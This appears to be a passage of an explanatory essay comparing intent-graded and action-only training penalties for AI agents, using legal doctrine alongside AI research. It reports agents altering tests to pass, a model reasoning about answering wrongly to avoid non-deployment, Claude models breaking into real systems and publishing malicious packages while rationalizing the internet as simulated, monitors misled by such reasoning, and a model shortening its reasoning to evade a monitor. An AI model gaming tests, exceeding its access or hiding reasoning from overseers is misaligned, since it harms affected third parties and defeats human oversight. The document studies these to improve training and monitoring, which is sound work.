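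Suppose that passing the tests is worth 1 to the agent and the effort of altering them subtracts 0.1, so altering them is worth 0.9. The alternative *b* is to leave everything alone, in which case the tests fail and the agent gets 0. If a pass were guaranteed, leaving everything alone would be worth 1. Since 0 < 0.9 ≤ 1, the agent intended to pass. It also intended the alteration, because leaving everything alone would again be worth 1 if someone else were certain to make the same edit.

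All of this is true of both attempt B and attempt C. The agent in B also did not intend, in this sense, to break a rule. Even if the rule were certain to be broken in some other way, the tests would still fail if the agent left them alone, so it would still have reason to interfere with them. Breaking the rule was a known side effect, which the definition is designed to exclude. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car, and the definition counts the loss of the car as unintended.

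Ashton objects to this narrow definition in a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), because it can excuse unacceptable outcomes as side effects. His extension would cover what the agent in B knew about the rule. An intent-based penalty that is harsher for B than for C therefore depends on the agent's knowledge rather than its purpose. A grader that checked only whether the agent meant to alter the tests would repeat the trial judge's mistake in *Morissette*.

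Ward and colleagues also propose testing for intent by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent's behavior changes. The tester doesn't need to know what the agent values. When a user feared a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 said to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance there.

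The test can also give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. A more likely explanation is that the extra sentence drew attention to the danger.

### The case for an intent-graded penalty

Suppose three agents have made the same edit to the same test file. One planned to cheat, one thought the file was obsolete, and one suspected that it was off limits but didn't check. They need different corrections:

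- The agent that planned to cheat wants the passing result, so if the developer locks the file, it will probably look for another shortcut, such as making the testing tool skip every test. The developer has to discourage cheating in general.
- The mistaken agent needs clearer instructions or a better label on the file.
- The indifferent agent understood the risk and ignored it, so it needs training that rewards checking first.

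A developer who sees only the altered file can't tell which of these problems to fix. Under the counterfactual definition, saying that an agent intended an outcome means predicting how it would act if circumstances changed. There is also reason to penalize a tendency to plan cheats more heavily than a misunderstanding about one file, because the tendency may appear in many other tasks and the misunderstanding may never recur.

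This is a good argument for finding out why an agent acted, but a weaker one for making the reward depend on the reason. A penalty is a single number, and the mistaken agent can't learn what its instructions meant from having it halved. The developer could use the reasoning to rewrite those instructions or design new training tasks, and still give all three edits the same penalty.

### Is intent only a human category?

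Some researchers think words like "intends" shouldn't apply to AI systems. Ashton replies that the law already convicts companies of crimes that require intent, and that New Caledonian crows bend wire into hooks to reach food. He concedes that a critic could say companies have intentions only because they are made up of people. The crows are better evidence, though they show at most that purposeful behavior doesn't require a human brain.

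Ward and colleagues try to avoid the dispute by defining intent through behavior. They acknowledge that almost anything that adapts when its circumstances change could count as having intent under this definition. A thermostat that switches off the heating when sunshine warms the room might qualify. They consider the label more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble a rational agent.

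A concept this thin can't support blame, so the objection succeeds against the argument from desert. It weakens the forward-looking argument much less, because a developer needs only a reliable prediction of whether an agent will look for another way around a locked file.

Knowledge and recklessness, the lower levels of fault, are harder to apply to some AI systems because both depend on what the actor foresaw. Ashton notes that some systems trained by reinforcement learning never explicitly predict the results of their actions, although they may plan implicitly. Such a system may have no forecast for an overseer to find. These categories are easier to apply to a reasoning model, since it often writes down the results it predicts before it acts.

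## When does the law hold people liable whatever they intended?

Under strict liability, defendants are liable for the harm they cause, regardless of what they wanted or foresaw. For example, a company that blasts rock near a village must pay for the windows it breaks, even if it took every sensible precaution. Strict liability is the legal counterpart of an action-only penalty. Lawyers and economists have long argued about when such rules work, and many of their conclusions apply to AI training.

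### Dangerous activities and defective products

The usual rule for accidents is negligence, under which a person who injures someone pays only if he failed to take reasonable care. The economist Shavell (2002) sets out the exceptions in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*. English and American courts apply strict liability to harm from wild animals, some fires, and "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, storing flammable liquids and transporting nuclear materials. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law by leading scholars, courts should consider whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk. Even careful blasting breaks some windows, and under a negligence rule the neighbors would have to pay for the repairs.

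The boundary of strict liability varies by country. American courts generally also require an activity to be uncommon before they impose strict liability for it. Shavell (2018) rejects this requirement in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. A driver who hits a pedestrian is strictly liable in France and Germany, but in the United States is liable only if negligent.

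Most American states also hold manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. A customer whose water heater bursts doesn't have to prove that anyone at the factory was careless. But whether a product counts as defective can depend partly on fault. If every unit has the same dangerous design, the manufacturer is liable only if it could have used a safer design at reasonable cost, and courts apply a similar test to missing warnings.

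An action-only grader has the same difficulty with definitions. Somebody still has to decide which actions are bad, even though the grader doesn't have to judge the agent's state of mind. For example, deleting a test is cheating in some tasks but is what the agent was asked to do in others.

### Crimes without a guilty mind

In 1846, an English court upheld a man's conviction for possessing adulterated tobacco, although he had no reason to suspect anything was wrong with it. According to the encyclopedia article *Strict Liability*, English and American courts began around then to hold that new statutes didn't require a mental state if they didn't mention one. Lawyers call many of these crimes public-welfare offenses. The Heritage Foundation's *The Mistaken Belief That All Strict Liability Crimes Are Morally Objectionable* quotes a passage of *Morissette* in which Justice Jackson traced them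 to crowded cities and mass distribution, which let one careless supplier of food or drugs harm many people.

The aim of such liability was to make suppliers more careful. In *United States v. Balint*, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the law may punish a careless seller of diseased food or poison who doesn't know what he is selling, "in order to stimulate proper care." The Court gave a fuller defense in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), which concerned the president of a company that had shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs. It admitted that convicting someone unaware of any wrongdoing could cause hardship, but said Congress had chosen to put that hardship on people who could at least find out about the danger rather than on "the innocent public who are wholly helpless."

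This reasoning can extend to a company's president. John Park ran Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found evidence of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and rodent-contaminated food there the next year. Park testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates," but he had received a government letter about similar conditions in Philadelphia, where largely the same people were in charge. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1975, holding that the food law demands "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" from managers with the power to prevent a violation. It also said that a manager who was powerless to prevent the contamination has a defense.

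The standard objection is that these laws punish blameless people. Justice Murphy made it in his dissent in *Dotterweich*, writing that "guilt is personal" and that nobody had shown that the company's president even knew of the shipments. Simons explains in *When is strict criminal liability just?* that the objection depends on a theory of what people deserve. Strict liability is hardly a problem if people deserve punishment for the harm they cause, but it seems plainly unjust if they deserve it only for being at fault.

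*Reflections on Prince, Public Welfare Offenses, American Cyanamid* calls public-welfare offenses "at best pointless and at worst counterproductive." In May 2025, the White House's *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations* called strict liability offenses "generally disfavored" and told agencies to consider civil enforcement instead.

The preference for civil enforcement seems sensible, because the objection is strongest when a conviction brings disgrace or prison. The crime in *Balint* carried a maximum sentence of five years, which is hard to defend for an innocent mistake. Making the blasting company pay for the windows is much easier to defend, since otherwise the neighbors would have to. A training update brings neither disgrace nor prison, so the objection is weak there unless a model can deserve blame.

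The impossibility defense is more useful to a developer. If a coding task has no honest solution, a penalty for altering the tests can't steer the agent toward one. At best, every attempt fails and the agent learns nothing. If the grader misses a cheat, only that attempt earns a reward.

### Shavell's comparison with negligence

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the two rules by the incentives they give people to reduce accidents. He assumed that people care only about their average gains and losses, and he ignored the cost of running the courts.

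Take an activity that can cause harm of 100. Spending more on care makes the harm less likely:

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost | Actor bears under strict liability | Actor bears under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Some | 3 | 4% | 4 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 2% | 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

The middle level of care is best for society, because moving from there to high care costs another 3 and prevents only 2 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the actor bears the total cost himself, so he also prefers the middle level. Under negligence, the court sets the required level of care at 3, and an actor who meets it pays nothing for accidents. If he took no care, he would bear 10, so he again spends 3.

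The choice of rule also affects whether the injurer does the activity at all. Suppose it is worth 5 to him. Under negligence he does it, because he spends only 3 on care and gains 2. But the activity costs society 7 in all, 2 more than it is worth. Under strict liability he bears the full 7, so he doesn't do it. Shavell gives the example of careful drivers, who under negligence will go for a drive on a whim because they don't pay for the pedestrians they injure. He shows that when only the injurer's behavior affects the risk, strict liability produces the best result and negligence doesn't.

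The result changes when victims can also reduce the risk. Even if strict liability protects only pedestrians who take proper care, those pedestrians will walk too much because drivers will pay for their injuries. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on harm and levels of care can prevent both too much driving and too much walking, because the driver and the pedestrian would each have to bear the whole loss.

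A training penalty avoids this difficulty because it compensates nobody. A developer who lowers an agent's reward for breaking a program still has a broken program, so he has good reason to write clearer instructions and lock important files. Shavell pointed out in 2002 that fines paid to the state would have the same advantage over damages paid to victims.

Courts also need less information under strict liability, because they only have to measure the harm. Under negligence, they must also find out how careful the defendant was and decide how careful he should have been. Shavell notes that a court can't realistically learn how often a driver looks in his rear-view mirror, so negligence gives drivers little reason to look more often. Under strict liability, a driver benefits from taking any worthwhile precaution, even one a court couldn't check.

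An action-only penalty works the same way, and it doesn't require knowing what the agent was thinking. If an agent checks its work in a way that prevents errors, training will still tend to reinforce the check even if the grader has never thought of it. The penalty also covers unplanned harm. An agent tidying a folder may delete a file that another program needs, and a monitor looking for bad intentions might find nothing to flag in what the agent wrote. If such accidents are common enough, a penalty for the damage can teach the agent to leave the folder alone when tidying it isn't worth the risk, whereas a penalty for careless reasoning would only teach it to tidy more carefully.

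Judging someone's care can distort his behavior too. A doctor who has listened carefully to a patient's heart may still order an unnecessary electrocardiogram because it leaves a record and he worries that a court won't believe he listened. In one of Shavell's examples, courts misjudge care by one level about a third of the time, and people respond by taking more care than is worthwhile. A grader that looked for signs of care in a chain of thought might likewise encourage a model to write whatever looks careful.

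### When harms go unnoticed

Now suppose that victims can trace only a quarter of harms to the person who caused them. Under strict liability, the actor's expected costs become 2.5 with no care, 4 with some care and 6.5 with high care, so taking no care is cheapest. Shavell's remedy is to divide damages by the chance of being sued. The actor then pays 400 for each harm traced to him, and his expected costs return to 10, 7 and 8.

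Negligence seems to work better than strict liability when detection is weak. With these numbers, strict liability stops encouraging care once victims trace fewer than half of all harms, while negligence works until they trace fewer than 30%. Taking care is more attractive under negligence because it removes liability altogether. But this advantage depends on making a careless actor pay for every accident, including those that care wouldn't have prevented. If he pays only for the accidents that care would have prevented, negligence also stops encouraging care below one half. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, dispute the usual view that negligence works better when defendants are missing or bankrupt.

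A grader in a training run might notice a quarter of altered tests. If a caught cheat earns 0 and any other passing attempt earns 1, cheating earns 0.75 on average. If honest repairs work 60% of the time, they earn only 0.6, so training favors cheating. The model doesn't have to do this arithmetic, because the updates follow the average reward over many attempts.

DeepSeek's formula for the advantage can cancel the effect of a harsher penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Multiplying the penalty by four would lower a caught cheat's reward to −3 and the average reward for cheating to 0. But if a group of 16 contains one caught cheat and 15 passing attempts, the cheat's advantage is about −3.87 whether its reward is 0 or −3, because the standard deviation also grows fourfold. The harsher penalty makes a difference only if the group contains a third kind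 of result, such as an honest failure. A developer could leave out the division, but catching more cheats would be better because each one the grader misses still gets a full reward.

Even with perfect detection, a penalty equal to the harm can be too small. Shavell describes someone who enjoys breaking his neighbor's windows. If society gives that pleasure no weight, damages must exceed both his pleasure and the price of the glass to deter him. Shavell doubts that society should ignore any kind of pleasure, but a developer can ignore an agent's gain from altering tests, since a pass obtained that way is worthless. The penalty should therefore remove the whole gain. A House committee had a similar worry about the food and drug law of 1906, reporting that some manufacturers regarded its penalties as "substantially a license fee for the conduct of an illegitimate business." The 1938 law at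 issue in *Dotterweich* increased them.

### When the actor can't pay

Strict liability also depends on the actor being able to pay. Someone who has only 40 treats a harm of 100 as if it were 40. His expected costs are 4 with no care, 4.6 with some care and 6.8 with high care, so he takes none. Weak detection makes this worse because the penalty must then be four times the harm, and someone with 100 can pay for the harm but not the penalty.

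Large companies face the same problem with very large harms. Shavell's example is a nuclear plant whose owner is deciding whether to add a concrete shell around the reactor. The shell would matter only in a catastrophe costing far more than the owner is worth, so liability gives him too little reason to build it. Proposals to make AI companies strictly liable for harms their models cause have the same limit.

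The law has several partial remedies. It can make an employer pay for what an employee does, since the employer usually has more money and some control over the work. It can also require people to have minimum assets before they engage in a dangerous activity, though this may exclude a poor person whose activity is valuable and fairly safe. Insurance helps less than one might expect. *The judgment proof problem* (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of coverage spends seven-tenths of the premium on liability he could never have paid, so he may sensibly decline to buy it. If he buys it, he may take even less care, unless the insurer can watch what he does.

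A model has no money to lose, but its reward can have a floor. If the lowest possible reward is 0, an agent that has already received 0 for failing its task loses no reward by also deleting the log that recorded the failure. This is much easier to fix than bankruptcy, because the developer can set a lower reward for worse conduct. However, the lower reward affects training only if the bad conduct occurs in training and the grader notices it.

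### Luck

Two roofers each throw a load of slates into the street without looking. One load kills a pedestrian and the other lands on an empty sidewalk. The roofers behaved identically, but only the first caused a death, and the victim's family can sue him for it. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. It leads back to the disagreement Simons describes. Someone who thinks people deserve punishment for the harm they cause will accept the difference between the roofers, while someone who thinks they deserve it for their faults will not.

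In tort law, how much a defendant owes can depend heavily on luck. A defendant who injures someone with an unusually thin skull must pay for the whole injury, even if most people would have suffered only a bruise. Shavell defends this by arguing that luck doesn't distort people's incentives. Suppose that carelessness causes an accident 10% of the time, and that an accident does harm of 100 in four cases out of five and 500 in the fifth. A careless person expects to pay 18, which equals the harm he can expect to cause. Courts could create the same incentive by charging 180 for every accident. But they usually find it easier to measure the actual harm, and the worst-injured victims would object to receiving less than they had lost.

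To remove luck entirely, the law would have to charge every careless person 18, whether or not an accident followed. A speeding ticket works roughly like this. This approach requires someone to observe the carelessness, which strict liability was meant to avoid.

In training, unequal treatment matters more because it adds noise than because it is unjust. Suppose a careless edit breaks something once in a hundred times. In about 85% of groups of 16 careless attempts, nothing breaks, every attempt earns the same reward, and the model learns nothing about the risk. When something does break, the update discourages carelessness, so a long enough run can still teach the model to be careful. A faster method is to penalize the careless action itself, such as editing a live database without first making a backup. The grader can check for a backup in the model's commands, so this is still an action-only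 penalty.

Attempt D also involves luck, since the agent planned to alter the tests but the file happened to be locked. Penalizing failed edits as heavily as successful ones removes much of luck's effect on the penalty.

### The wrong standard, and harms too rare or too grave

Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to decide how careful people should be, but it still has to value the harm correctly. If the court in the previous example valued the harm from every accident at 100, a careless person would expect to pay 10 instead of 18. He would refuse to spend 12 on a precaution that prevented the accidents entirely, even though it would be worth the cost.

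Graders in training often have a harder task than courts, because they measure a substitute for what the developer wants, such as whether software passes unit tests instead of whether it works. If the tests miss a serious bug, the agent that wrote the bug gets full reward, whatever it intended. If a test is wrong, as in the coding problems that Azarbal and colleagues used, correct code fails and code written to satisfy the test passes. An action-only penalty enforces the developer's standard even when that standard is flawed.

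Some harms are too rare for the model to learn about from results. If an agent's usual way of working causes a disaster once in 100,000 attempts, a training run of 50,000 attempts has about a 61% chance of containing no disaster. The model could then go into use with the habit intact, and millions of uses would probably bring many disasters. Other harms are so grave that a developer can't allow even one for the sake of training.

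The law often deals with such risks by setting rules in advance. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations in choosing between regulation and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm could pay for it, whether they might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. The case for regulation is strong when the harm would be grave and nobody could pay for it. For example, a government can ban trucks carrying explosives from tunnels before one explodes.

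A developer can do something similar by building simulated tasks and penalizing dangerous actions in them, such as switching off a safety system, even when no harm follows. This approach has the weakness Shavell sees in regulation generally, which is that rule-writers can cover only the dangers they know about. An agent might cause the same disaster through a series of actions that each look harmless, and the only early warning might then be in its reasoning.

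## Can an overseer know what an AI intended?

A penalty that depends on intent needs a grader that can tell a planned cheat (attempt B) from an honest mistake (attempt C), even though the altered file looks the same in both. The obvious place to look is the chain of thought. How much a grader can learn from it depends on its faithfulness and its monitorability, two properties that are easy to confuse.

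### Faithfulness and monitorability

Reasoning is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the behavior, but to be monitorable it only has to let a monitor predict that behavior. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang et al.), the technical paper behind OpenAI's December 2025 study, gives the example of a model that reasons faithfully in French while its monitor doesn't understand French. Reasoning can also be monitorable without being faithful. A model might write "Let's hack" after its network had in effect already settled on the hack. The sentence would misdescribe how the decision came about, but a monitor could still use it to block the edit.

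In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning was faithful. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The researchers then trained a model in six environments where following a hint to a wrong answer earned the reward. The model learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

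These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's experience, in which a monitor caught many hacks by reading the reasoning. A likely explanation is that following a hint takes almost no work, whereas tampering with a testing tool takes several steps that a model usually has to work out in writing.

Guan and colleagues divide tests of monitorability into three types:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the agent's prompt and ask whether a monitor can tell how the change affected the agent's behavior. In one test, the prompt warned that a model with advanced cybersecurity knowledge would not go into use. The model then reasoned about choosing a wrong answer on purpose.
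- **Process tests** use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a math problem that requires one of a handful of theorems. The monitor looks for one of those solutions in the reasoning.
- **Outcome-property tests** use tasks where the result gives the agent away. If an agent passes the tests in an impossible coding task, it must have subverted them, and the monitor looks for evidence that it decided to.

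Intervention tests matter most for an intent-graded penalty. The grader already has the altered file and needs to know why the agent altered it.

The researchers score monitors with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. How often a model misbehaves doesn't by itself change the score, so the score allows fair comparisons between models. Monitors that saw only the reasoning scored much higher than monitors that saw only the actions and final answers, and monitors that saw everything scored highest. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's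 reasoning about them also helped.

A monitor with a good score can still make many false accusations. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 altered test files are deliberate cheats and the rest are honest mistakes. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheats and clears 95% of the mistakes has a g-mean² of 0.76. It flags 40 cheats and about 48 mistakes, so a developer who penalized every flagged attempt as a cheat would give the harsher penalty to more mistakes than cheats.

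### The Claude incidents

In 2026, Anthropic had to judge what several of its models had believed while breaking into other people's computer systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which each had to find a secret piece of information on a target machine. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later found a fourth. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

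In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the main public repository for the programming language Python. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all run by security companies to check new packages, and the model then got into one company's live database. The model kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. At one point it wrote that a website's defenses against bots smelled "like the REAL internet." In its next step, it wrote that uploading the software to the real repository would not be okay, then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

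In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to think its targets were part of the exercise. By September, it said it had been too quick to judge the models' beliefs from their own statements. It now blamed the models' biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence selectively to justify what they were doing, and their recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

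To test for bias, the researchers showed the tool results that Mythos 5 had received, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized such signs only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in as many as 88% of its answers. By action 250 of about 1,880, the figure had fallen to roughly 15%. The model admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note (27%, against 13% otherwise). When it conceded some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it took back the concession 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions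 only 7% of the time.

A person who answered as the model did would lose people's trust, but Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

### Changing the evidence

The most informative test was resampling. The researchers returned to a point in the transcript, edited what the model had just seen, reran the model from there and counted how often it still took the action in question. The counterfactual test of intent guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent's behavior changes. Resampling can test a belief in a similar way, by changing the evidence for it. If Mythos 5 went ahead because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it.

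Evidence that the target was real usually didn't change what the model did. When this evidence was added just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, whatever the evidence suggested. In one run it wrote that the target was either real or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless."

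One edit did stop the original upload in every run. The researchers added a line stating that the model had reached a live host on the public internet, though in 22% of runs the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Its belief therefore made some difference, since it would stop if it was certain that the target was real, but not if it thought the target only might be. This is closer to recklessness than to purpose or knowledge.

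Resampling gave different results for the two other models that Anthropic studied in depth:

| Model | What it wrote | What happened after edits |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Evidence that it was real changed what the model wrote but hardly changed what it did |
| Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company, but part of the exercise | A notice that access was not permitted cut actions against the company from about 69% of runs to 23%, and a direct instruction cut them to zero |
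| Internal research model | The internet was a replica | The model stopped in 100% of runs if the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and in none if they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated |

Opus 4.7 is a fairly good real-world example of attempt C. Its belief that it had permission explains what it did, since it mostly stopped once the evidence contradicted that belief. But it had hardly examined the belief. It questioned whether it was authorized in only 1.5% of reruns, and when researchers asked who had given it permission, it admitted every time that it had no permission.

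The internal research model had at least investigated whether the internet was real, using about 50,000 tokens before it reached the wrong answer. It later recognized a real company's name and stopped its attack. That may have been luck, because it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point. When the researchers gave it a way to quit a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its original target. The model in the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had tried to quit its impossible task eight times, but the command didn't work.

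Resampling has weaknesses as evidence of intent. The reruns began partway through a transcript that already contained the model's earlier choices, which seem to make it more likely to continue. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs if it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Some of what looks like indifference to evidence may therefore be a habit of carrying on. AI graders also did much of the sorting of results, and Anthropic was judging its own models, although it has given the research organization METR access to investigate independently. Finally, a developer can rerun a serious incident many times, but would struggle to afford this for every altered file in a training run.

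### A monitor misled by the reasoning

Anthropic also checked whether its offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterward, would have caught these incidents. It would probably have missed the worst one. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because references to a simulation led it to classify the activity as allowed. It flagged about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning.

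This is the reverse of what OpenAI's tests usually find. Reasoning that contains something like a confession helps a monitor, but an excuse can mislead it. The monitor would have flagged the internal research model, but probably only because that model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it. An overseer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate any case that either run flags. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which it built to block escapes from test environments, reliably caught the behavior.

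A penalty that depends on intent would be vulnerable to the same error. A grader that believed what Mythos 5 wrote would have given it the smaller penalty meant for honest mistakes.

### Looking inside the network

The researchers also searched for signs of doubt in the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. One of their two tools, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a paragraph of explanation. The other, the T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

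Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in the reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's explanations indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. The T-lens found signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often when the model was calling the environment simulated (11.6% of positions) than in comparison text (8.2%). Consistent signs of rationalization also appeared in 103 (4%) of the 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless.

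These differences are small, and Anthropic treats them as weak evidence. The autoencoder's explanations can be false, and the T-lens scores only single words. An explanation such as "building a justification for continuing" might only describe the text the model was writing, since the model was arguing that it was in a simulation. For now, Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The activation tools seem more useful for choosing which transcripts to examine closely than for setting the size of a penalty.

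### Willful blindness

Courts infer intent largely from conduct because they can't rerun a defendant's decision with different evidence. Jurors may infer intent this way but don't have to. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their actions, because the prosecution has to prove intent.

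The law also has a doctrine for people who avoid learning an inconvenient fact. The leading modern case is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied everything except the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It had bought the SEB fryer in Hong Kong, so the fryer had no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. When SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe SEB's patent, Pentalpha argued that it hadn't known about the patent.

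The Supreme Court ruled against Pentalpha. Borrowing from criminal law, it held that willful blindness counts as knowledge if the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The second requirement separates willful blindness from recklessness. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge.

Mythos 5 probably wouldn't meet this test. When researchers asked it at one point how likely its target was to be real, it answered 5%, far from a high probability. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real, which Anthropic calls negligent, but failing to check is different from deliberately avoiding the answer. Five times it noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. That looks like indifference, although it never wrote this while considering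 a harmful action. Recklessness fits better because, when asked around the time it chose its plan, the model usually acknowledged that it might affect real systems.

### Should a sincere but biased belief excuse?

Suppose Mythos 5 sincerely believed that it was in a simulation, so far as a model can believe anything. Whether that belief would be a defense depends on the mental state that the offense requires. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist." A sincere belief therefore defeats a charge that requires knowledge, even if the reasoning behind it is poor. If a jury had believed that Morissette thought the bomb casings were abandoned, he would not have been guilty of theft, even if a more careful man would have asked. If the offense requires only negligence, an unreasonable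 belief is no defense.

A developer has less reason to be lenient. One argument for excusing mistakes is that people deserve fair warning, but Mythos 5 had plenty of warning. Future risk also counts against leniency, because an agent that interprets evidence in whatever way lets it finish the task is likely to misread the next warning too.

Excusing an AI's harmful actions because it sincerely believed its environment was fake could also excuse too much. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they had written, correctly, that the environment was fake, so the excuse would apply to all their failures.

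The bias may come partly from training. Many training tasks are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one is often right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training attempts, the model justified reckless or dishonest behavior on the grounds that its environment was simulated. But Anthropic didn't find a single root cause, and the behavior became less common as training went on.

Additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a partly trained version of Mythos 5. Anthropic continued the model's training with a broader set of tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, and its average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased. The released version scored about 4.1. In one of the added tasks, a legitimate obstacle prevents success, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. That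 reward depends on what the model does, so this kind of training may reduce biased reasoning without anyone grading the reasoning.

### Is written reasoning becoming less informative?

Mythos 5 at least wrote down its plans, and it never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. Other models may reveal less. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a test called CoT-Control, in which 13 models had to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a given word. Their success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. According to the researchers' forum post, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answers.

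This was reassuring because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning probably can't keep a plan out of it either. But following a user's instruction to avoid a word is only a proxy for hiding a plan from a monitor. OpenAI also said it didn't know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low.

By September, *The Information* had reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had an architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, identified the technique as recurrent depth. It sends information through some of the network's layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before it has to write anything. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quoted the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development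 for AI security/safety to date." OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company was committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable. Constantin pointed out that people on both sides of the dispute had co-written Korbak et al. (2025), which warned that monitorability might be fragile.

OpenAI acknowledged a decline when it released the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though also better aligned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included results from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI):

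| UK AISI's measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning | 48% | 93% |
| Length of math problem it could solve half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The institute cautioned that the last figure may be too high, because Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

OpenAI also tested Astra by instructing it to attack a decoy system. When the prompt mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and a monitor that could see only the reasoning missed attacks that it otherwise always caught. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught them all. Astra usually succeeded when OpenAI told it to do badly on a test without being detected. But when it had to secretly solve difficult math problems that required long calculations during other work, a monitor with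 access to everything always noticed.

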